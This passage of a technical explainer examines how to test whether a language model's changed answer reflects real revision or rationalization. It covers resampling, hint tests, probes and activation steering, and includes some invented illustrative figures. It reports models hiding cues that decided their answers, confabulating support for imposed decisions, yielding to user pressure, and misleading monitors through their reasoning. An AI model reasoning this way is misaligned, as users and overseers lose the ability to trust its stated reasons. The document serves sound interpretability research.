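| Step 7 kept, but step 5 replaced by filler | 86% | ±7 |

Step 7 raises the share of D by 54 points. The margin of error for the difference between two independent sets of runs is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, about 11 points here, so sampling error can't explain the rise. Replacing step 5 with filler leaves the share of D almost unchanged, so merely disrupting the trace doesn't restore Mercury.

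When the investigator replaces step 7, 28% of runs still end in D. When the investigator also stops the model from returning to spin, only 9% do. The difference is 19 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the model probably found the same reason again in many of the runs that still ended in D when only step 7 was replaced.

When a run returns to spin, it is safer to go back to the sentence where spin reappears and have the model write something else than to discard the run. Discarding is easier but could bias the result. Short runs have less time to return to spin, so the remaining runs would be unusually short, and they might end on Mercury more often for that reason.

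With 100 runs per condition, the investigator can easily miss small effects. If both shares are near 50%, even a 13-point difference is within the margin of error, and halving that margin takes four times as many runs. The investigator should also choose the step before collecting these runs. Someone who tests every sentence and reports the largest effect will tend to overestimate it, and should repeat that comparison with fresh runs.

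The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence with 100 continuations would take about 14,400 runs for an average trace. Forced answers can narrow the search, but the investigator should start resampling well before the forced answer changes, since the decisive sentence may be a plan whose result comes much later.

### If B comes back

If removing the point about spin restores Mercury, but the filler controls don't, that point helped cause the change to Jupiter. This is the strongest evidence of genuine revision that a text edit can give, whether or not the reason was good.

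A step's wording may also matter more than its argument. Step 7 doesn't name Jupiter, so it can't have worked by repeating the new answer, but step 9 does name it and could have worked that way. To test step 9, the investigator can replace it with a sentence that mentions Jupiter but not spin. If D remains just as common, the name alone may have been enough.

The result also doesn't rule out an earlier cause outside the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which a wrong hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added increasingly long portions of that trace to a prompt without the hint and had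 the model continue from each portion 100 times.

The more of the trace Macar and colleagues moved into a prompt without the hint, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had shaped the reasoning, which then affected the answer even without the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the term describes such traces better than "rationalization" does. A deletion test on one of these traces could correctly show that the text affected the answer without showing that the hint had shaped the text.

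### If D survives

If the model still answers D after the edit, the stated reason may have had no effect on the answer, which would have to be true if the model was rationalizing. But the model may also have restated the reason in other words, which the investigator can check by reading the continuations. Or it may have had another sufficient reason. For instance, if the trace also includes the claim that giant planets tend to spin fast, either reason could lead to Jupiter, so the investigator has to test removing each alone and both together. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet fully handle such cases.

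The model may also have worked out the reason without writing it, which is harder to rule out. Most models will have been trained on text that gives the length of Jupiter's day, and deleting a sentence from the trace doesn't remove that knowledge. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* raises this problem as an objection to altering traces and relies mainly on cutting them, but a model can also reason silently after a cut.

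Editing the written reasoning can't show whether the model reasoned silently about spin or whether the stray tag produced D and the argument about spin played no part. To find out, the investigator has to leave the reasoning unchanged and remove the tag.

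## Looking for an unstated cause of the new answer

The simplest test of the stray tag is to run the planets question with and without it, letting the model write a new trace each time. If the model answers D with the tag and B without it, the tag may have influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this paired-prompt test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). That paper added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

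Mirtaheri and Belkin ran the test on a large scale with three small open models: Qwen-3-8B with thinking switched on, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from MMLU, AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (common sense). They used three types of hint. A sycophancy hint attributes an answer to an expert. A consistency hint puts the answer in an earlier reply attributed to the model. A metadata hint marks the answer as correct in a tag, as in the planets example.

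They hinted at every option in turn, including the one the model would have chosen anyway, and sorted the responses into three categories. Here is what each would look like if the model answers B without a hint:

| Category | Hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | D | D |
| Resistant | D | B |
| Aligned | B | B |

Consistency hints produced the most motivated responses and metadata hints the fewest. Models followed hints least often on algebra and most often on common-sense questions. The ranking of hints depends on their wording, though. Young's consistency hint, which only mentions a previous conversation, changed answers less often than his metadata hint did.

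### Why one pair is not enough

Mirtaheri and Belkin used greedy decoding and ran each prompt once. Repeating the same prompt would give the same trace, but any change to it, even an extra blank line, slightly alters the probabilities of the next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change may lead the model to pick the other one and then write a very different trace. Adding a tag could therefore make the model switch to D regardless of the tag's content.

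Their data allow a rough check on this. If a model answers B without a hint and the hint points to D, an accidental switch could land on A, C or D. We'd expect about twice as many accidental switches to land on A or C as on D. Switches to options the hint didn't point to were uncommon, so accidents probably explain only a small part of the motivated responses, though we can't tell which ones.

With ordinary random sampling, a single pair is even less reliable. Suppose the tag has no effect and the model answers D in 34% of runs with or without it. In 22% of single pairs (0.66 × 0.34), the model would still answer D with the tag and something else without it.

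It is better to sample each prompt many times. These invented results come from 100 runs per prompt:

| Prompt | Runs ending in B | Runs ending in D | 95% margin for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 57% | 34% | ±9 |
| Tag marking D | 28% | 66% | ±9 |
| Tag of the same length marking nothing | 55% | 36% | ±9 |
| Tag marking C | 40% | 21% | ±8 |

Tagging D raises the share of D by 32 points, with a margin of about 13. The empty tag has almost no effect, so the presence of a tag doesn't explain the rise. Moving the tag to C lowers the share of D, which confirms that the model responds to the tagged letter.

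Even this clear result doesn't show whether the tag caused the answer in an individual trace. Without the tag, 34 runs in 100 would have ended in D anyway. If the tag never turns a D into another answer, it caused about half of the D answers in the tagged runs (32 of 66).

Researchers often decide whether a hint worked on a question by setting a cutoff for how much it raises the rate of the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues used a 10-point cutoff, with 100 samples with the hint and 100 without it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) required a rise of more than 20 points but used only ten samples per condition. If the model gave the hinted answer half the time with or without the hint, the question would pass the first cutoff by chance about 9% of the time and the second about 13%. Fewer questions pass by chance when the model rarely gives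 the hinted answer, but an investigator should still confirm any single case with fresh runs.

The investigator should also take the early reading on both prompts, with and without the tag. A reading taken before the model writes its first word depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in all 100 runs. If the probe and forced answers give B in both cases, any influence of the tag on the answer must come later.

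### Through the text or around it

A tag can change the answer by changing what the model writes, or it can act on the answer directly. Rerunning the question without the tag measures both effects together. To separate them, the investigator can do what Macar and colleagues did with hints, and have the model finish its tagged traces in a prompt without the tag, starting just before the conclusion. If T₁ stands for traces written with the tag and T₀ for traces written without it, the total effect splits into two parts:

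direct effect = P(D | tag, T₁) − P(D | no tag, T₁)

effect through the text = P(D | no tag, T₁) − P(D | no tag, T₀)

Suppose the model answers D in 66% of runs with the tag, 58% of runs where a trace begun with the tag is finished without it, and 34% of runs that never had the tag. The tag's direct effect is then 8 percentage points, and the other 24 points of its effect come through the text of the trace.

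*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* applies this idea to traces that reach a suggested answer without mentioning the cue. The researchers cut each trace every four sentences and sampled 30 answers at each cut without the cue. The first cut where the suggested answer reached 50% of the samples shows how early the text carries enough of the cue's influence to produce that answer half the time.

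An unstated cause can influence the answer through the text by keeping the model from raising doubts. In Macar and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. In the planets trace, a similar influence might lead the model to write "wait" after Mercury but not after Jupiter, even if every statement about both planets is true.

A model can also change its answer while its written reasoning still supports the old one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged them eight times in a row. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to experts or to other people's opinions, or suggested a wrong answer, but offered no new evidence. In one case, the question was where tonsillar tissue is found, and the user challenged the model by asking "Are you sure?" The new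 trace again concluded that the answer was C, which is correct, but the model answered D.

They counted such cases by taking the first round in which a correct answer became wrong and using a language model to extract the trace's conclusion. The questions came from a general-knowledge set and from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options.

| Model | General knowledge: trace still correct (answers that changed) | MMLU-Pro: trace still correct (answers that changed) |
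|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 50.7% (67) | 50.0% (40) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 12.8% (179) | 14.6% (82) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.7% (14) | 52.9% (17) |
| Gemma-4-31B, thinking off | 19.0% (21) | 22.2% (9) |

About half of Qwen3-32B's first wrong answers with thinking on were therefore unsupported final switches. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, identified the same conclusion in 86 of 100 such traces, no clear conclusion in 13, and a different conclusion in one.

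Li and colleagues argue that a separate reasoning trace creates the gap, because the figure is lower with thinking off. But a low figure is unsurprising in that mode, since there is little separate text that could disagree with the answer. The model also changed its answer much more often with thinking off, so the two figures cover different sets of questions.

Right after the trace in these unsupported switches, the correct letter was still the most likely one 84% of the time, with an average probability of 0.82. Li and colleagues think that the user's suggestion then overrides it as the model writes its reply. Chance may also explain some cases. A model that gives the right letter an 82% probability and samples its answer will pick another letter 18% of the time, and the analysis selects the runs that went wrong. The study also had no round in which the user only repeated the question.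 An investigator who suspects pressure from the user should add one to see how often the answer changes without pressure.

### What activations add to the paired test

When a model gives the hinted answer, its response could be motivated or aligned, and a single trace may not show which. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether activations could distinguish the two. For sycophancy and metadata hints, they excluded every trace that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the probes could not rely on an open mention of the cue.

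Their probe, a recursive feature machine, scores a new activation vector x by comparing it with each training vector x′:

K(x, x′) = exp(−(1/L) √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)))

K is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by L. The matrix M determines which differences between the vectors count most, and training adjusts M over ten rounds to emphasize the differences that best predict the label.

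For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small language model, served as a monitor. It received the prompt, a description of the hint, the full trace and the answer, then scored from 0 to 1 whether the reasoning model would have answered differently without the hint.

They measured both methods by AUC, as Cox and colleagues did for their probes. Suppose three motivated cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two others score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a motivated case with one of the others, and the motivated case scores higher in five, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUC measures how well a method ranks cases. It doesn't measure what share of flagged cases are truly motivated, which can be low if motivated cases are rare.

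At the end of the trace, the probes separated motivated from aligned responses much better than the monitor did for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama. Probes that read the activations before the first word did about as well as the monitor with the whole trace. In a broader early test, the probes distinguished motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones with an AUC of 65% to 82%.

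The comparison with the monitor favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor was a small model working from instructions. A stronger monitor might narrow the gap.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. In an aligned case, the hint points to the answer the model would give without it, while in a motivated case it points to a different answer. A probe could tell the cases apart by detecting a conflict between the hint and the answer the model would otherwise give, whether or not the model goes on to rationalize. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features help cause the answer. For the planets prompt, a high probe score would be a reason to run the paired test, but could not replace it.

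### A signal that fades and returns

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named, a task they call hint recovery. In their example, Qwen on MMLU with a sycophancy hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the beginning of the trace, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and returned to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer.

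For Qwen and Gemma, the probe's accuracy at the end of the trace was above 86% in every setting, and it remained high even when the model didn't follow the hint. The rise at the end is therefore not due only to the probe reading an answer that matches the hint.

An investigator could easily mistake this curve for a change of mind. Suppose an answer probe has learned to detect tags. On the planets trace with a tag on D, it might output D at first, B while the text discusses Mercury, and D again near the end. The model may have favoured D throughout, but it would look as though it had abandoned D and come back to it, or had switched from B to D if the investigator started measuring in the middle.

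The hint also remains in the prompt, where the model can use it at any point, so the model may still be using it even when a probe can't recover it from a token in the middle of the trace. Forcing answers at the same points can help. If the forced answers stay on D while the hint signal fades, the model's preference probably didn't change, but if they move to B and back to D, it probably did.

### Cues that take effect during the trace

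The tag could overturn a genuine early verdict of B only if it took effect partway through the trace. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) provides evidence that cues can do this. Duszenko gave four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, conversations in which a user shares a personal story or uncertainty and then suggests a wrong answer to a science question. The study used only questions that the model usually answered correctly without the conversation.

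For each sentence in a trace, he generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it:

importance = share correct from before − share correct from after

He calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 points.

In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it refers to the tsunami and leans towards the user's suggestion. The log ratio of the two answers' probabilities falls from +5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithm is natural, the odds go from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

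In this case, an outside cause overturned the early answer partway through the trace, and that cause is named in the trace. In the Llama-based model that Duszenko studied most closely, the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in the sentences that committed the model to a correct answer.

He concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it in advance. His linear probes support this only weakly. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class, 50% for guessing) was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor, and it rose by only 8.5 points in the smallest model. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a more flexible probe and could partly predict a hint's effect at the same early stage, so a weak signal there may reflect the type of probe.

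The continuations are better evidence, because they show how a sentence changes the answer the reasoning reaches. But Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in a set where only 101 traces ended on the user's suggestion, which is hard to reconcile with his definition of an anchor. If all the anchors came from those traces, each trace would have about 14. Every anchor would have to cut the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, and the share would have to recover before the next one.

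### Influence is not yet rationalization

An expert's opinion is evidence, so if a friend who knows astronomy says the answer is Jupiter, it is reasonable to give Jupiter more weight. A tag that marks the correct answer can be evidence too. A paired test showing that a cue influenced the answer therefore doesn't by itself show rationalization. The investigator also has to check whether the trace discloses the cue and whether the model really re-examined the question.

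| | The model re-examines the question | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The trace discloses the cue** | Open use of a second opinion, followed by a check | Open deference: "The tag marks D, so I'll answer D" |
| **The trace omits the cue** | Incomplete account of a real revision | Rationalization, if the trace offers other reasons for D |

A trace can look like a re-examination when none took place, so the investigator has to tell revision from rationalization by testing whether removing the argument about spin changes the answer.

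A model can defer to a source openly and still be choosing its answer badly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how models judge sources, with and without reasoning. Four models trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, and reasoning didn't correct this. If such a model names the source it followed, it has disclosed its reason, even though the reason is a poor one.

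Several studies have measured how often models disclose hints that changed their answers. In the best-known one, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young reports.

Young gave twelve open models 498 questions with the same six categories of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a text hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across hint categories, it ranged from 35.5% for consistency hints to 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key.

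For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. He ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero, so some of the switches may be accidental.

The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. Young's second method counted a trace as disclosing the hint if it contained certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor said, and asked a panel of models about the rest. For sycophancy hints, this gave a disclosure rate of 97.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 53.9%. Many traces apparently mention the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion decided the answer. An investigator examining a single trace should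 therefore look for words that use the cue as a reason, not just mention it.

An investigator who sees only the final reply will miss many disclosures of the hint. In a rougher keyword count across Young's models, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final replies.

### Causes that nobody removes

A paired test can only find a cause that the investigator thinks to vary. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under four names, stereotypically Black or white and female or male. The name influenced how the model reasoned about an applicant, but models almost never mention ethnicity or gender when reasoning about job applications. An investigator who removed only hints and tags from the prompt would have missed the name's influence.

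The cause may lie in the model's training rather than in the prompt. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train preferences into Llama 3 8B, such as taking a small reward now over a larger one later. They then gave the model a list of principles that called for the opposite choice. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less and increasingly misread them to justify its trained preference. In one trace, it chose the immediate reward and argued that it might not need the larger one in a year.

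The same pattern appeared in five settings, including one where the model was trained to comply with harmful requests. The strongest evidence that training was the cause comes from two models, one trained towards safe choices and the other towards risky ones. Each model's reasoning explained away principles that called for the opposite choice.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, but they use the term differently from Mirtaheri and Belkin. They mean reasoning biased towards a conclusion the model already favours, which they distinguish from unfaithfulness. A trace could accurately record biased reasoning that led to the answer. Deleting the argument from the trace might then change the answer without revealing the trained preference behind it.

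Reading the trace can also make a violation harder to spot. As the monitor, Llama 3 8B flagged some violations when given only the answer but approved the same answers after reading the reasoning. The number of these cases grew over training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

The study has two weaknesses. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and in four settings the main prompt also asked the model what it thought the right response was before it worked through the principles, which invites the model to justify that response afterward. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

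To test for a cause like this, an investigator has to run the same prompt on the model from before and after training and compare the results. That requires a saved copy of the earlier model, which most people outside the company that trained it don't have.

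## What happens when a decision is imposed by steering

Instead of searching for the cause of a changed answer, researchers can supply one. In steering, they add a vector to a model's activations while it runs:

x′ = x + αw

Steering adds αw to x, the activation vector at some layer and token. The vector w is a direction that a probe associates with a decision, and α sets the strength of the push, with a negative α pushing the other way. Suppose w points from "no" to "yes", and the model switches to "yes" when researchers add it. If an equally large push in an unrelated direction has no such effect, they know that w caused the switch. Unlike a hint, w isn't in the prompt, so the model can't read or quote it. Researchers can then see what reasons the model gives in its trace for a decision that they imposed.

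### Flipping yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues steered the five small models whose early answers they had decoded, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. None is a reasoning model, so the prompt asked them to think step by step. The four tasks covered anachronisms, social behaviour, the plausibility of sentences about sport, and logical deduction. The probes were weakest on logical deduction, and their AUC on the sport task was between 0.81 and 0.96.

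Before steering, the researchers tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with similar reasoning that contained a mistake changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms. The models could therefore often answer without reasoning and still change their answers when given a contrary argument, so an early answer does not make a later revision suspect.

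The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer at every token after the prompt. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction. This control is essential when a question has only two possible answers, because steering that merely disrupts the reasoning leaves the model guessing, which changes about half its answers. The flip rate for random vectors did level off at around 50%.

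In an earlier version of the abstract for *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso reported that steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. The current version emphasizes the comparison with random vectors, which is more informative. The probe's direction flipped more answers than random vectors in every combination tested. The difference was clearest in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

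The two groups of questions don't quite match, because the random-vector group also includes questions the model had answered incorrectly. Wrong answers are probably easier to change, so this would tend to make the probe's advantage look smaller than it is.

### False premises and unsupported conclusions

Cox and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini, another language model, to evaluate traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It judged whether the stated premises were true and whether the answer followed from them.

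| | Answer follows | Answer doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| **At least one premise false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one confabulation, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and accepted a sentence about him that it had correctly rejected before. In a case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B repeated the prompt's statement that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then labeled that claim implausible.

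In a random sample of 200 classified traces, the judge found 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 cases of non-entailment and 5 of sound reasoning. Hallucination became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of these traces probably reflect damage to the model rather than an attempt to justify an answer. When the judge labelled the 200 traces again, it gave 81.5% the same label.

The mix also depends on the model and task. In an earlier post on Gemma 2 9B, Cox and colleagues reported 34 cases of non-entailment and 31 of confabulation among 69 flipped answers about sport.

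The post suggests that the model plans an argument for the imposed answer. Another possibility is that steering changes what the model takes to be true, and the trace then faithfully reports those altered beliefs. Cox and colleagues find this unlikely. For an implausible sentence about sport to seem plausible, the athlete and the action have to belong to the same sport, and random errors would seldom produce that match. The false premises also involved many sports, so steering did not simply turn everything into one sport.

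This objection is weaker than it looks. In all three confabulations quoted in the post, the model identifies the athlete's sport correctly but falsely claims that the action belongs to it. For example, it states that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player and that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. The researchers think their probe detects a general concept such as plausibility. Strengthening a concept like "these things go together" could produce such claims in any sport, without the model planning a defence of its answer.

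Non-entailment is harder to explain in this way, because the premises stay true. Cox and colleagues take it as evidence that steering can change the answer without going through the text. But they also steered the answer tokens, so steering may have changed the model's choice only there. They acknowledge this and leave it to future work to stop steering before the answer. That control is feasible, since *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes experiments that steer models towards emotions such as fear, including a version that steers only the trace.

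### A reasoning model that hardly moved

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and even there steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors. They suggest that reasoning models work out most answers in their written reasoning and depend less on an early preference.

If so, revisions by reasoning models are more likely to be genuine, but a failed steering attempt is weak evidence for this. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique.

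### Flipping decisions to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues managed to steer whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, called a tool, meaning an outside function such as a weather lookup. They used two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The second, drawn from the BFCL benchmark, mixes simple tool requests with requests that none of the available tools fits.

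Probes predicted the decision before the first word of the trace, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dropped early, at about 5% of the way through the trace, and returned almost to 1 by the end. The drop could mean that the model was really uncertain, or that its activations mostly encoded the next few words.

The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. The remaining cases would be the natural place to look for reversals, but the researchers didn't analyse them separately.

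To steer, they took the average activation before a tool call, subtracted the average before a decision not to call one, and added the result throughout the prompt and the response. They call a push towards a tool call injection and a push away from one suppression. Each test used 100 new cases in which the model had originally made the opposite decision. These are the flip rates at the strongest setting:

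| Model and benchmark | Suppression, thinking on (off) | Injection, thinking on (off) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% (18%) | 62% (29%) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% (20%) | 53% (27%) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% (–) | 21% (–) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% (–) | 79% (–) |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a vector of similar size that separates "true" from "false" in an unrelated logic task. It flipped no decisions in either model, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the flips and suggests that few of them were due to chance. However, the control tested only one unrelated direction, and the paper reports it in a footnote.

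Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with thinking on. If the trace only justified a decision the model had already made, we would expect similar flip rates with thinking off. The written reasoning may have helped the imposed decision persist to the end of the response, since the model reads its own biased sentences as it goes. But the researchers steered every token, so longer responses also received more steering.

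The decisions that flipped also tended to have longer reasoning traces before steering. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the unsteered traces averaged 420 tokens where injection later succeeded and 158 where it failed. The traces were longer for flipped decisions in all eight comparisons, although one difference was tiny. Steering may therefore have worked mostly on close decisions.

### The Baby Shark case

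In one When2Call example, the user writes "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B recognizes that it can't play audio and declines. The probe had estimated a 16% probability of a tool call.

Under injection, the trace starts in much the same way, with an acknowledgment that the request is about music, not volume. The model then writes "Wait", makes several guesses about what the user might want, concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and calls the tool.

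A reader who asked the four questions for reading a revision would distrust this trace even without knowing about the vector. No new fact prompts the change, the conclusion doesn't follow, and the objection in the trace that the tool can't play music goes unanswered.

A suppression example is more worrying. A user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model promptly calls a search tool. With steering, it reasons at length about the tool's description, which gives "New York, NY" as an example city, then concludes that the user should also have named a state and requests one. This reason is fussy but specific, and it comes from the prompt, so someone who saw only this trace could easily take it for the real cause of the decision.

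### How the judges classified the traces

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and chose one of six categories:

- **Seamless divergence:** the response argues fluently for a different action, with no visible conflict.
- **Confabulated support:** it invents facts, values for the tool's inputs or intentions of the user.
- **Constraint override:** it admits an obstacle and then dismisses it on weak grounds.
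- **Inflated deliberation:** it hedges and rechecks much more than the unsteered response.
- **Decision instability:** it argues for one action and then shifts towards another.
- **No meaningful difference:** the two responses differ only superficially.

The judges agreed on 602 of about 800 pairs. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 1 in 36, but two judges picking evenly from six categories would agree one time in six. Adding up both models and both benchmarks gives these totals for the pairs on which they agreed:

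| Category | Injection, flipped | Suppression, flipped | Injection, resisted | Suppression, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless divergence | 1 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Confabulated support | 108 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Constraint override | 48 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inflated deliberation | 0 | 29 | 28 | 76 |
| Decision instability | 4 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| No meaningful difference | 0 | 0 | 120 | 119 |
| Total | 161 | 88 | 154 | 199 |

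When injection succeeded, 97% of the traces invented support or dismissed an obstacle. When suppression succeeded, fewer than 5% did.

Much of this contrast comes from the task. In When2Call, about seven in ten of the requests where the model shouldn't call a tool either lack information or have no suitable tool. A model that calls one anyway has to make up a value or ignore the mismatch, and the judges' definitions count both. A model that declines to call a tool only has to raise a doubt. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how readily models rationalize in general.

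Decision instability most resembles a reversed decision, because the reasoning in the trace visibly favors one choice and then changes direction. It accounts for 36 of the 249 flips, and 24 of those come from suppressing GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL.

The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison between two unsteered responses, so it is unclear how often the judges would find confabulation in ordinary reruns.

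Many responses kept the original decision despite the steering, and most of their traces looked normal. The other traces contained many doubts that didn't change the decision. In one example, a model under suppression was asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. Its trace raised the possibility that the tool accepted only cities, and the option of asking the user to pick one. The model then made the same call as before, but its trace was 3.57 times as long.

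In another case, the user asked for an application's name and version. Under injection, the model began its trace by saying it would call an unrelated weather function. It then went through its tools and declined, as it had without steering.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a more explicit kind of recovery. They steered models off topic and found that some interrupted themselves with phrases like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while still being steered. This happened in 3.8% of cases for Llama-3.3-70B and less often in smaller models. A steered model that writes "wait" can therefore be either correcting the imposed change or giving in to it.

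### Why these results don't give a rate

The experiments show that a model can write a fluent defence of a decision that researchers imposed on it. They don't show how often unsteered revisions are rationalized in this way, because the researchers supplied the hidden cause in every case. Estimating that rate would require knowing how often similar hidden causes arise without steering.

The pushes were also very large. At α = 12, Esakkiraja and colleagues added twelve times the average difference between the two kinds of decision at every token. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that pushing activations far enough can switch on "hidden pathways", parts of a network that can affect behaviour but are inactive on normal inputs. So a steered trace may come from a process that ordinary traces never use.

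The planets question also differs in timing. Both studies began steering no later than the model's first word, so they imitate an early commitment that the model goes on to defend. On the planets question, the model favours Mercury first and switches to Jupiter halfway through.

### Testing an ordinary overturned verdict

To study that switch, an investigator could steer along the direction that separates the two answers. The investigator would resample the planets question many times, force an answer after each step, and average the activations where the forced answer was B and where it was D:

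v = μ(B) − μ(D)

As with probes, it is better to group examples by forced answers than by final answers. The investigator should also balance the two groups by step and by the planet the text has just named. Otherwise v may only separate sentences about Mercury from sentences about Jupiter.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* offers an alternative, which is to steer a direction, located at each answer option in the prompt, that represents whether the model takes that option to be correct. Steering along this direction made models confabulate a reasoning trace for the chosen option. The paper found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that needed step-by-step maths. This method targets one option among several, but the steering acts from the start unless the investigator switches it on later.

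With v in hand, the investigator can remove the preference between B and D while the model writes, using

x′ = x − ((x − m) · u) u

where m is the midpoint between the two averages and u is v scaled to length 1. This moves the activation to a point halfway between B and D along that direction and leaves everything else alone. The investigator removes the preference from the first step to step 9, lets the model write freely, and counts how often the point about spin appears. An unsteered copy of the model then reads the text and answers. If the argument about spin exists only to defend a hidden decision for D, it should become rarer. If it comes from examining the question, it should remain about as common and still lead to D.

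Strengthening B tests whether the argument affects the answer. The investigator keeps the text fixed and adds αv from step 7 onward, stopping before the answer. One version of the text contains the point about spin, and the other has filler in its place. For each version, the investigator measures the strength at which half the answers return to Mercury.

Suppose the steering strength needed to dislodge D is 2 with the filler and 5 with the real argument (the numbers are invented). The argument then makes D harder to dislodge, so it influences the answer. This comparison could reveal an effect that a deletion test misses because the model is already almost certain of D.

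| Explanation | Preference removed while the model writes | B strengthened against a fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading: D from the start | The opening about Mercury stays; the argument for D may become rarer | Depends on how D arose |
| Genuine revision, better or worse | The argument for D stays about as common and still leads to D | Returning to B takes a stronger push when the argument is present |
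| Rationalization of a hidden decision for D | The argument for D becomes rarer, though D may survive | The argument makes no difference to the push needed |
| Unsupported final switch | There is still no argument for D | D survives if its cause acts at the answer |
| Mixed case: a cue starts a real re-examination | As for genuine revision | As for genuine revision |

The mixed case looks like genuine revision in both columns because the cue is still in the prompt, so steering doesn't replace the paired-prompt test. It also doesn't settle every case of rationalization. The stray tag could produce D again as soon as the steering stops, so the removal test has to cover the argument as well as the answer.

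### Controls that the test needs

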